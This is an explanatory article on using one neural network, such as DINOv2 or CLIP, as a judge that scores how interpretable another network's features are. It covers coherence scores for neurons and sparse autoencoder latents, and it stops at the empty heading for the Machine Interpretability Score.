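# Using one neural network to judge the interpretability of another network's features

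## Features, activating images and image encoders

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. With image models, they usually take one part, collect the images that activate it most strongly, and look for what those images have in common. This takes time, so researchers often use a separate neural network, an image encoder, to measure how similar the collected images are to one another. The average similarity serves as a score for how interpretable the part is.

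Pach, Karthik and colleagues give a typical example in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. In CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text, they found a neuron that fires for a wide range of objects, from cellphones to rulers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small add-on network, on the same layer, and one of its units fires for parrots. To compare the two, they ran a large set of images through DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained separately, and averaged the similarities between images, giving more weight to images that strongly activate the neuron or unit being scored. The parrot unit scored higher, and the scoring didn't require anyone to inspect the images.

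A *feature* is a single quantity, in a network or in an autoencoder attached to it, whose activation someone wants to interpret. The neuron and the parrot unit are both features. CLIP is the *judged network* and DINOv2 is the *judge*. A feature's *activating images* are the images on which it is most active, and a *coherence score* is any score that rates a feature by how similar its activating images are to one another.

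### Neurons and superposition

For every image, a layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and a neuron is one position in that list. Some neurons are *monosemantic*, meaning that they respond to one recognisable thing, such as a dog's snout or the colour red. Many others are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a classic example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the neuron was responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues synthesised images that activate it strongly. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common theme.

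One common explanation for why training would produce this is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in tiny networks. One model had two dimensions to represent five concepts. When the concepts were always present, the model represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the model kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

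The pentagon illustrates polysemanticity. If one corner lies on the horizontal axis, the concept at that corner has a horizontal coordinate of 1, its two neighbours have about 0.31, and the remaining two have about −0.81. Somebody who studied the horizontal axis as a "neuron" would find that it responds strongly to one concept and weakly to two unrelated ones. This interference does little harm, because rare concepts seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, concludes that rare concepts are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. Real layers also have far more than two dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

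Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something in the architecture makes individual coordinates special, such as an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream of a transformer (the running total that every layer reads from and adds to) has no such step, so we have little reason to expect its coordinates to line up with concepts. Yet Pach and colleagues took most of their CLIP neurons from the residual stream. The theory roughly predicts that those neurons will score poorly, so they are a fairly weak baseline for a sparse autoencoder.

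### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, the obvious next step is to go looking for the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does this with an encoder and a decoder. Take an activation vector v with d numbers in it. The encoder subtracts an offset b, multiplies by a matrix and applies a nonlinearity σ. The result is a new and usually much longer list of numbers, the *latents*, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies the latents by another matrix and adds the offset back, which gives an approximation v̂ of the original vector:

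latents: φ(v) = σ(W_encᵀ (v − b))

reconstruction: v̂ = W_decᵀ φ(v) + b

In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error between v and v̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the latents. The SAE therefore learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, and each latent is the weight on its direction.

The number of latents divided by d is the *expansion factor*; Pach and colleagues tried values from 1 to 64. TopK SAEs enforce sparsity by keeping the K largest latents and setting the others to zero. The BatchTopK variant instead keeps an average of K latents per image across a batch. Matryoshka SAEs arrange the latents in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

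Sparser SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately. In CLIP's last layer, the SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained explained 74.9% of the variance in the activations at K = 50, 66.8% at K = 20 and 31.3% at K = 1. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few latents but has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that recognisable concepts will emerge as a by-product, but any given latent may not represent one.

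### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An *embedding* is the vector that an encoder assigns to an image or a text. To compare two embeddings a and b, researchers mostly use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

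Suppose an encoder gave each image only two numbers, and two photos of parrots got (4, 3) and (3, 4). Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A photo of a ruler gets (3, −4). Its similarity to the first parrot is 0, and to the second it is −7/25, or −0.28. By this measure, a feature that fires for both parrots is tight, unlike one that fires for a parrot and the ruler. Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, and their embeddings often cluster around a few directions (*anisotropy*), so two unrelated photos can score well above zero.

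### How the judges learned what is similar

The judge's training, not the formula, determines which images count as alike. Commonly used judges were trained either on images with captions or on images alone.

CLIP and SigLIP learned from captioned images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes a training set of 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. According to *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023), an image encoder and a text encoder train together on batches of N pairs, learning to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N false pairs, which match an image with another image's text. SigLIP uses the same kind of data but classifies each pairing separately as true or false.

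This objective compares images with text, never with each other, so two images end up close together when their captions are similar. A studio portrait and a cartoon of a macaw differ in colour, texture and outline, but their captions probably share a word. One would therefore expect CLIP to treat images as similar when people describe them similarly, and to be less sensitive to differences that captions leave out. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that CLIP also learns to spot text in images, because captions often repeat words that are visible there.

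DINOv2 was trained on images, without text. During training, two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same photo, and the student is adjusted until its output matches the teacher's. The student also has to match the teacher on image patches hidden from the student. DINOv3 also learns from images alone, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues note in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) that its objective explicitly promotes local features, which respond to a confined region of the image.

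Two crops of one photo usually share an object, its colouring and texture, the lighting and some of the surroundings, and any of these can help the student match the teacher. Similarity in a DINO model should therefore reflect visual resemblance in a broad sense. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and found some for object contours, perspective lines and cast shadows, and others for whole-image properties such as illumination, motion blur and artistic style. This is good evidence that DINOv2 encodes these properties somewhere, but weaker evidence about how much each one affects the similarity between two whole images, because the latents for lighting and style fire only on "register" tokens, extra tokens separate from the class token commonly used as the image's embedding.

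A caption-trained judge and an image-only judge could easily rate the same feature differently. If a feature fires for violins in photographs, in paintings and on shop signs, the caption-trained judge should rate its images as more alike than the image-only judge would. The opposite seems likely for a feature that fires on blurred green backgrounds, regardless of what is in the foreground. These are expectations based on the training objectives, not measurements.

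### Why researchers wanted an automatic judge

An SAE can be very wide. The preprint of the CLIP study, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports that the CLIP layers it uses have 1,024 or 768 dimensions, so an SAE with an expansion factor of 64 has 65,536 or 49,152 latents.

Vision models have too many features for people to inspect them all. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers to test 767 units in nine models. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, put the cost of that study at $12,000 or more. They wanted to examine over 70 million units in 835 models, and estimate that human testing would cost more than a billion dollars. At the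 earlier study's rate of roughly $16 a unit, testing a single sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents would cost about a million dollars. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, also say that relying on human inspection prevents scaling. Their tool embeds each neuron's activating images with a model such as CLIP, which they describe as a "semantic expert".

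The cost argument is strongest for scoring individual features. Colin and colleagues paid some 440 participants $2.95 each, or around $1,300, to test about 6,000 features from six models. The study was this cheap because they wanted to compare whole models, and a pilot had shown that testing many features helps with that more than testing each one repeatedly. But one or a few responses per feature are too few to give each feature a dependable score, which anyone who wants to pick the clean latents out of an SAE needs.

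### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers use "interpretable" for at least three properties, and a feature may have one of them without the others.

A coherence score measures how similar a feature's activating images are, according to the judge. Human raters in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* answered a similar question about pairs of image grids: "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?"

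A person may be able to name what the images share. Colin and colleagues showed participants nine activating images of a feature, with heatmaps marking where it fires, and a synthetic image that activates it strongly. They asked participants for a short description, then scored each description by its similarity to the images in CLIP's shared space for images and text. They also measured how well different people's descriptions agreed. Images can be easy to name even if they look different, as most people would describe a violin, a drum kit and a harp as "musical instruments". People can also lack a word for a set of nearly identical textures.

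A person may be able to predict what a feature will do on new images. In their 2023 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine strongly and nine weakly activating images for a unit, then asked which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Colin and colleagues instead asked participants to click on the place in a new image where they thought the feature fires. Prediction can fail even when the activating images look alike and the feature seems easy to name. For example, a person might name a feature "parrot" because its activating images all show parrots, but the feature may fire for anything bright red and green, and only images from outside that set would reveal this.

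It is harder to say how much these properties diverge in practice. Among the six models that Colin and colleagues tested, those with higher average scores for locating features also tended to have higher average scores for describing them, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 for the two measures of description. But averages for six models can correlate even when scores for individual features do not, and Colin and colleagues point out that people may be able to locate a feature they cannot describe, or name one easily and then fail to locate it. Participants' own sense of understanding was a poor guide, since they felt most confident about the features of DINOv2, on which their descriptions agreed least.

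## How a coherence score is computed

To compute a coherence score, a researcher picks images for the feature, crops them or leaves them whole, runs them through the judge to get embeddings, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs. The published scores mostly share the embedding and cosine steps but differ in which images they include and how they weight them. These choices can change a feature's score substantially even when the judge is the same.

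### Choosing the images

The simplest approach is to use a fixed number of top images. SemanticLens uses the 30 images that activate a neuron most. Dreyer and colleagues chose 30 because a neuron's average embedding, which they use to label and search for neurons, had converged by then in their ImageNet experiments. This doesn't directly show that 30 images are enough for a stable average similarity. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, uses the top 100. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the top 20.

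A fixed number of images suits some features better than others. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photos, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If a feature responds to one breed of dog, its top 30 will cover most of the relevant photos. If another feature responds to dogs in general, 30 photos are a small fraction of those that activate it, and they might all happen to show the same breed. If a feature fires on only eight images, the other 22 places go to images that don't activate it. Neurons differ in how specialised they are, which is roughly why Pach and colleagues avoid a fixed set.

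Another option is to score a feature on every image that activates it above a threshold. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose output is very wide and never negative, which makes its features sparse without a separate autoencoder. They set the threshold at 0.001 and leave out features with fewer than two images above it, choosing these low values to include more features. The resulting image sets are large. On about 1.2 million ImageNet photos, their sparser model has 344 active features per photo, and 85.5% of its 55,296 features are active somewhere in the dataset. That is about 8,700 photos per active feature on average, all with equal weight. If a feature activates strongly on 500 photos of parrots and very faintly on 8,000 assorted others, the assorted photos will dominate its score.

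Pach and colleagues use all the images and weight each one by how strongly it activates the feature. This method needs no cut-off, but the score then depends on the whole distribution of activations, including the weak ones.

The pool of images also matters. If it contains no images of a feature's concept, whichever other images activate the feature most will represent it.

### Whole images or crops

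A judge normally computes a single embedding for each image. If a feature responds only to watermarks, the embeddings of its activating images will still mostly reflect the beaches, dogs and shop fronts behind the watermarks, so the feature may score poorly.

SemanticLens crops each image to the region that contributes to the neuron's activation. Dreyer and colleagues find this region with Concept Relevance Propagation, which traces the activation back through the network to the input. They crop out parts of the image whose relevance is below 1% of the highest value. Concept Relevance Propagation wasn't available for vision transformers, so they approximate the region for those models with an enlarged spatial map.

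PURE also crops images, and one of its examples shows the problem with using whole ones. A neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its images also contain aeroplanes or boats. Dreyer and colleagues found that these extra objects distorted comparisons between the network's own activations on full images. The same problem would probably affect a judge that embeds full images.

Irrelevant content can also raise a score. If a feature fires on birds' feet, most of its images may show a bird on a branch in front of blurred leaves, and the judge may rate them as similar because of the leaves. Cropping helps here too, but the score then depends on the method that locates the region. If that method picks the wrong region, the judge will compare the wrong things. Tight crops also remove context and may look unlike the photos the judge was trained on.

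Pach and colleagues embed whole images. This is fairly natural because they trained their CLIP autoencoders on the class token, so each latent has one activation per image and no map of where in the image it fires.

### The MonoSemanticity score

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) of Pach and colleagues starts from N images. Write s_nm for the cosine similarity of the judge's embeddings of images n and m, and a_n for the feature's activation on image n. The first step rescales the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

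ã_n = (a_n − min a) / (max a − min a)

Each pair of images then gets a weight, the product of its two rescaled activations:

r_nm = ã_n ã_m

The score is the weighted average of the similarities over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ r_nm s_nm / Σ r_nm, summing over n < m

A pair of images gets a large weight only if both activate the feature strongly. If one image activates the feature fully and the other doesn't activate it at all, the pair's weight is zero.

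Take four images with activations 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. These already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling leaves them alone. The fourth image drops out because its weight is zero in every pair. Suppose the first two images have a similarity of 0.7, the first and third 0.1, and the second and third 0.05:

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.560 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
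| 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Sum | 0.98 | | 0.574 |

The score is 0.574/0.98, or 0.59. An unweighted average of the three similarities would be 0.28. The weights raise the score because the two images that activate the feature strongly are the two that look alike.

The formula in the paper's preprint divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. In the example, that would give 0.574/6, or about 0.10, and every further image that doesn't activate the feature would push the result closer to zero. A feature could score 1.00 only if every image in the dataset activated it fully. Yet the preprint reports scores of 1.00 for sparse latents, and its table of the best CLIP scores matches the one in the published version. The preprint's formula is therefore almost certainly a misprint, and the published one is the better choice for reimplementing the score.

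Dividing by the sum of the weights means that subtracting the minimum is the only part of the rescaling that affects the score. If you double all of a feature's activations, the numerator and the denominator both grow fourfold and the score stays the same. An SAE latent that is zero on most images already has a minimum of zero, so the rescaling doesn't change its score. The rescaling has a large effect on the score of a raw neuron, because its activations can be negative.

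With 50,000 images there are about 1.25 billion pairs, but nobody needs to list them. Let u_n be the embedding of image n, scaled to length 1. The squared length of the weighted sum Σ ã_n u_n contains every pair's contribution twice, plus each image's product with itself. Subtracting the self-products gives:

MS = (|Σ ã_n u_n|² − Σ ã_n²) / ((Σ ã_n)² − Σ ã_n²)

In the example, the numerator is 2.798 − 1.65 and the denominator is 3.61 − 1.65, which again gives 0.59. The judge embeds each image once, and every feature can reuse the embeddings, so scoring another feature takes one weighted sum over the images.

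### Clarity

Clarity, which SemanticLens uses, is the plain average similarity of a feature's n activating images:

Clarity = Σ cos(v_i, v_j) / (n(n − 1)), summing over all i ≠ j

Dreyer and colleagues give a similar shortcut. If L is the squared length of the average of n embeddings, each scaled to length 1, then Clarity equals (nL − 1)/(n − 1). When the embeddings all point the same way, L and Clarity are both 1. When they cancel out, L is 0 and Clarity takes its lowest possible value, −1/(n − 1). This minimum is −1 for two images but about −0.03 for 30, because 30 vectors can't all point in opposite directions from one another.

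If a feature fires equally on n images and is zero on all the others, its MS equals the Clarity of those n images. The two scores diverge when activations are uneven. Clarity, as SemanticLens computes it, uses only the images that activate the feature most strongly. A neuron whose 30 strongest images all show parrots will get a high Clarity even if it also responds at half strength to rulers, phones and cakes. MS also takes these weaker images into account, and they may far outnumber the parrots.

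Dreyer and colleagues intend Clarity to measure how easy the images' common theme is to grasp. They expect it to be low when the images contain a lot of distracting background, or when the concept is so abstract that the images seem unrelated at first glance. A low Clarity therefore doesn't imply that a feature responds to several concepts.

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin and colleagues also call their measure Clarity, but they apply it to uncropped images above the threshold and average the result over all active features. Their scores are hard to compare with those from SemanticLens, because *Sparse CLIP* averages over thousands of whole photos per feature and SemanticLens over 30 crops. The scores also cover different shares of each model's features, since the active share on ImageNet varied from 41% for one of the autoencoders they tested to 88% for one of their own models. Qin and colleagues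 report that share next to the score.

### Features with two meanings

Because Clarity is an average over pairs of images, a feature with two tight groups of images can have the same Clarity as a feature with one loose group. Suppose 15 of a feature's images show parrots and 15 show rulers, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. Its Clarity is 0.49, the same as that of a feature whose 30 images all have a similarity of 0.49 to one another.

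SemanticLens has a separate polysemanticity measure for this. Dreyer and colleagues split the activating images into two clusters with a standard clustering method, add up the embeddings in each cluster, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1. The result is near 0 when the two sums point in nearly the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The parrot-and-ruler feature scores 0.89, and the evenly loose feature scores 0.07 if the clustering splits its images in half.

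Polysemanticity ignores cluster sizes. Suppose 29 of the images show parrots and one shows a ruler, with the same similarities as before. Clarity is 0.85, because the ruler appears in only 29 of the 435 pairs. But if the clustering puts the ruler in its own cluster, polysemanticity is 0.89, the same as when half the images were rulers. A single image can make a feature that otherwise responds to one thing look polysemantic, so it makes sense to read the two measures together, along with the cluster sizes. Two clusters may also be too few, because if a feature responds to cats, cars and violins, the clustering has to group two of the three together.

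Dreyer and colleagues also tried an alternative that measures how much Clarity rises when you score each cluster separately. It matched their human raters' judgments less closely.

PURE addressed the same problem a year earlier using distances. It embeds a neuron's 100 cropped images with CLIP, splits them into two clusters with k-means (an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre), and computes the average straight-line distance between images in the same cluster and the average between images in different clusters. A large difference between the two averages suggests that the neuron has two meanings. If two embeddings have length 1 and cosine similarity s, the distance between them is √(2 − 2s). In the parrot-and-ruler example, the distances are 0.45 within clusters and 1.34 between them, a difference of 0.89.

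They used this to find polysemantic neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet image classifiers. Some neurons combined visually unrelated things, while others combined things that looked alike. For example, one responded to white spots both on dark round objects and on birds' wings. Whether the second kind should count as polysemantic is debatable, and we can't decide that from the distance. K-means also splits images in a way that makes the clusters compact, so even images with no natural groups will usually show larger distances between clusters than within them. The difference is therefore better for ranking neurons than for deciding whether a particular neuron has two meanings.

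PURE's main purpose was to split such neurons. For each image that activates a neuron, the method calculates how much each neuron in the layer below contributed. It then clusters the images by those contributions and treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron. Measured by the same CLIP distances, this separated the images better than clustering them by the layer's activations. PURE acknowledges that this measure assumes the embeddings of large pretrained models are an ideal indicator of what people find interpretable, and leaves tests with human feedback to future work.

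### Redundancy

A layer's features can be very coherent and still repeat one another. SemanticLens measures this redundancy by representing each neuron as the average embedding of the images that activate it. For each neuron, Dreyer and colleagues find the highest cosine similarity to any other neuron in the set, then average these maximum values over the set.

Dreyer and colleagues caution that two neurons can be redundant in meaning without doing the same job. The stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a network that tells the two animals apart may use them very differently. They also found more redundancy in wider networks such as ResNet101, which they think may make those networks more robust. Some of the increase could come simply from having more neurons to compare, since adding neurons to a set can never lower an existing neuron's highest similarity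 to another neuron and will often raise it.

Redundancy can also be measured without a judge. In the preprint, Pach and colleagues compare SAE latents by how many of their top 16 images they share. Of about 75 million pairs of latents, only some 16,000 shared any image, and in 20 pairs the shared images made up more than half of the combined set. They conclude that the latents represent very distinct concepts. But the images came from a training set of over a million photos, so two latents for parrots could easily have different top 16 images. The two latents' average embeddings would still be close together, so the measure in SemanticLens would probably detect the repetition.

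### Comparing with random images

A raw similarity score means little until you know how similar random images are. Qin and colleagues report this baseline next to their scores. Their sparser model has nearly the same Clarity on ImageNet (0.559) as on a sample of web images (0.557). But random pairs average 0.485 on ImageNet and 0.422 on the web images, so the model is 0.074 above the baseline on ImageNet and 0.135 above it on the web images.

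Yan and colleagues build the comparison into the score. For each feature, they embed the top m images and also m random images, and compute all the similarities within each set. Call the similarity of images i and j in the top set S⁺_ij, and the similarity in the same position of the random set S⁻_ij. Their first score, EmbSim, is the average relative gain over all i ≠ j:

EmbSim = average of (S⁺_ij − S⁻_ij) / S⁻_ij

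The second, WinRate, is the share of positions in which S⁺_ij is larger than S⁻_ij.

EmbSim divides each top pair's gain over its matching random pair by the random pair's similarity, then averages the results. If the top pair has a similarity of 0.6 and the random pair has 0.4, the pair adds 0.5 to the average. This works reasonably well when random similarities are well above zero. But with the same top pair, a random similarity of 0.01 gives 59, and one of −0.01 gives −61, so a few such pairs can determine the score. It would be safer to divide the average gain by the average random similarity, or to subtract the baseline without dividing.

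WinRate doesn't have this problem. It runs from 0 to 1, and a feature with randomly chosen images should get about 0.5. But it counts a win by 0.01 the same as a win by 0.5, so it can't distinguish a fairly coherent feature from a very coherent one if both beat nearly all the random pairs. Yan and colleagues introduced WinRate because similarities have different scales for images and texts. Their main results average WinRate with EmbSim, which reintroduces EmbSim's instability.

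Both scores also work for text. CLIP's image and text encoders share the same output dimensions, so each dimension has a set of most activating images and a set of most activating texts. Yan and colleagues embed the top texts and score them in the same way. This is useful for dimensions such as number 242, whose top texts express strong emotion, with words like "terrifying" and many exclamation marks, but whose top images have no clear pattern. A score based only on images would make this dimension look uninterpretable.

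### Dense features

A feature is dense if it is active on most images. CLIP's raw neurons are dense, and they all get nearly the same MS score. The preprint reports an average of 0.0135 for the neurons in each of the five layers it examines, with standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.0004. The best and worst neurons in every layer both score 0.01 to two decimal places.

MS probably gives almost equal weight to every image for these neurons, so it returns the average similarity of the whole dataset. This is more likely than thousands of neurons at different depths all being equally incoherent. Pach and colleagues don't offer this explanation, but it follows from the formula and fits the fact that the same neurons all score about 0.48 when CLIP is the judge.

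This happens because subtracting the minimum gives zero only to the neuron's most negative activation. If the neuron's activations follow a bell curve, then over 50,000 images they will extend about 4.2 standard deviations either side of the average. An image with average activation therefore gets a rescaled activation of about 0.5, and one three standard deviations above the average gets about 0.86. Only about 67 images will be at least that far above the average, and pairs among them account for about six millionths of the total weight. If all 67 were copies of one parrot photo, MS would rise by about 0.000006.

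MS barely reflects what the images that most strongly activate a raw neuron have in common, so a score of 0.01 isn't evidence that they have nothing in common. Setting all of the neuron's activations below three standard deviations to zero would leave the order of the top images unchanged, but MS would then be an average over 67 images and could be much higher.

This affects one of the main findings about SAEs. Pach and colleagues report that about 90% of latents score higher than the original neurons even when the SAE is no wider than the layer, and they conclude that sparse reconstruction in itself separates concepts better. The comparison overstates the difference, because any feature that is zero on most images avoids being averaged over the whole dataset, whether or not it represents a concept. Sparse reconstruction may well separate concepts better, and their example of the neuron that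 fires for cellphones and rulers is some evidence for this. A fairer test would score the neurons and the latents on the same number of top images, or apply a threshold to the neurons first.

Density may also explain part of the effect of sparsity. In the preprint, the average MS falls from 0.37 for an SAE with K = 1 to 0.07 for one with K = 50. Pach and colleagues conclude that a stricter limit on active latents produces more monosemantic features. But the average latent fires on more than 50 times as many images with K = 50 as with K = 1. It presumably fires weakly on many of them, and these images pull the score towards the baseline.

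The results in *Sparse CLIP* give mixed support to the idea that density lowers scores. One autoencoder that Qin and colleagues tested has over 10,000 active features per image. Its Clarity on web images is 0.450, not far above the baseline of 0.422, but on ImageNet it scores 0.521, about the same as an autoencoder with roughly 900 active features per image.

### Rare features

Features that fire on very few images have the opposite problem, because their scores depend on a handful of pairs. Wide SAEs have many such features, because the number of active latents per image stays near 20 as an SAE gets wider, so the average latent fires on a smaller share of the images. The table shows this for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, with MS values from the preprint. The second column is an estimate for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, based on the average number of active latents per image.

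| Expansion factor | Images per latent (estimate) | Average MS | Best MS | Worst MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 320 | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| 16 | 80 | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 23 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

As width increases, the best score rises but the worst score falls, and the average is lower at the largest width than at the smallest. Pach and colleagues present the rise in the best score as evidence that wider SAEs find more monosemantic units, but we would also expect scores to spread out in both directions if many of them are based on few images. A small set of images doesn't inflate the average score, because the expected similarity of randomly chosen images doesn't depend on how many are chosen. But it makes individual scores noisier, and the best of 49,152 noisy scores will tend to be very high.

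A negative MS puts an upper limit on the effective number of images behind it, k = (Σ ã_n)² / Σ ã_n². This equals the number of active images when they all have the same activation, and it is 2.2 in the four-image example. By the same reasoning that limits Clarity, MS can't fall below −1/(k − 1). The lowest MS in the preprint is −0.14, for a latent in layer 17, so k is at most about eight for that score.

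The scores of 1.00 probably come from similarly small sets. An average similarity has to be at least 0.995 to round to 1.00, and a latent that Pach and colleagues show, whose images are all close-ups of koalas, scores 0.9. Reaching 1.00 seems to require nearly identical images, such as two copies of one photo or consecutive shots from the same camera. Such images produce nearly identical activations, so a latent that fires on one will almost always fire on the other. If it fires on nothing else, its MS will be close to 1 whatever the photo shows. Neither version of the paper gives this explanation, but looking at the images for the top-scoring latents would be an easy way to check it.

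The score is undefined for a latent that fires on only one image in the dataset, because every pair has zero weight and the formula divides zero by zero. In an SAE with 12,288 latents, Pach and colleagues found ten that fired on fewer than 16 training images. The validation set is less than a twentieth the size of the training set, so such a latent would fire on less than one validation image on average. *Sparse CLIP* requires at least two images per feature, which avoids the division by zero, but a score from two images is still only the similarity of a single pair. A higher minimum would help, and so would reporting the effective number of images with each score.

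### Broad and narrow concepts

Even with plenty of images and no weak activations, a broad concept will usually score lower than a narrow one. In their preprint, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photos of living things labelled by species. They gave its five groups of latents the same sizes as the first five levels of the dataset's taxonomy, from 3 latents for the kingdoms to 1,536 for the families. The species in a latent's top 16 images tended to be more closely related in the later groups, although the trend wasn't perfectly steady. Average MS rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last, and the best score in a group rose from 0.11 to 0.76.

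Pach and colleagues conclude that the most specialised latents are in the last group, which seems right. But a latent that fires for all insects and nothing else responds to one concept, just as a latent for a single family of beetles does. The insect latent would get a lower MS because a butterfly and an ant look less alike than two beetles do. A low score can mean that a feature mixes unrelated concepts or that it represents a single broad one, and we can't tell which from the average similarity alone.

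## Simulating the tests that people take

Researchers can use a judge to simulate an experiment in which people study a feature's activating images and then predict how the feature will respond to new ones. The feature's score is the simulated participant's success rate rather than an average of similarities.

### The human test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) introduced the human version of the test. It tested whether synthetic images, which an algorithm optimises to activate a feature, help people understand that feature. In a typical trial, the participant sees two new photos, the *queries*, between nine *reference images* that activate the feature strongly and nine that activate it weakly. One query comes from each end of the feature's activation range. The participant picks the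 one they think activates the feature strongly, rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learns the right answer.

Participants were right about features of InceptionV1 92% of the time with natural photos as references, 82% with synthetic images, and close to 50% with no references, so they couldn't work out the answer from the queries alone. With a single natural photo as a reference, they were right 73% of the time. People who knew the field did no better than people who didn't. The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, but Zimmermann and colleagues found the same advantage for natural photos when they ran the test on nine models in 2023.

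That larger study recruited crowd workers, who had to pass at least five practice trials. They then did 40 real trials, mixed with five obvious ones to catch anyone not paying attention. About 30 people answered for each feature, and the feature's human score is the share of correct answers. If people are right 80% of the time, a score based on 30 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which limits how well any automatic score can match it.

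The test is deliberately easy because its queries come from the extreme ends of the feature's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two ResNet-50 models with the same references but less extreme queries, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic references it fell almost to chance. In a collection of a million photos, the image at the 99th percentile ranks about 10,000th, so it still activates the feature far more than most photos do. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign of separate groups. Separate groups could have meant that a feature responded to one thing at its highest activations and to another slightly below them, which would have made the harder test unfair.

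Features that people found easy at extreme activations didn't reliably stay easy at more moderate ones. A high score on the standard test therefore means that people can recognise what activates a feature most, but it is much weaker evidence that they understand the feature's ordinary behaviour.

The 2023 study also tested whether the activations alone, without a judge, could predict human scores. Neither the sparseness of a feature's activations nor how tightly they cluster within an image was reliably related to the scores. The sparseness result is interesting because the MonoSemanticity score depends heavily on sparseness. The team released the responses as a dataset, ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability (IMI), so that others could look for better predictors.

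### Choosing the closest image

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participant with a simple rule:

1. Take the nine images that activate the feature most.
2. Compute the similarity of each query to each of the nine, and keep the highest value for each query.
3. Choose the query with the higher value.
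4. Repeat for many pairs of queries and report the share of correct choices.

The rule never looks at the weakly activating references, although the human participants saw them.

They tried three measures of similarity. The crudest compares the average colour of two images. LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, compares the responses of several layers of an image classifier, using learned weights. The most abstract checks whether two images have the same class label, so its value is either 0 or 1.

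Klindt and colleagues compared only LPIPS with human data. They gave the rule the same queries that people had seen for a ResNet-50 and checked whether it chose the same image. They report the agreement as an AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.71 in the network's early layers and was lower in the later ones. They called this a good first proxy, with room for improvement, and limited most of their later analysis of artificial networks to an early layer. They ran the colour and label measures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They had no human answers for those images, so we don't know how closely either measure matches people's choices.

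The rule was still useful for comparing sets of features. Klindt and colleagues clustered a layer's activations with k-means and treated each cluster as a feature. New activations were easier to predict for the clusters than for single neurons by all three measures, and the clusters' advantage was largest for colour. They found a similar advantage in untrained networks, so at least part of it doesn't depend on learning.

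They used the simulated test only as a check, because its accuracy was often at or near 100%, which made good features hard to tell apart, and because it took more computation than their main score. That score was coherence, the average LPIPS similarity of a feature's top five images. The k-means clusters scored higher on coherence than the features of a sparse autoencoder, which scored higher than the neurons.

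### The Machine Interpretability Score

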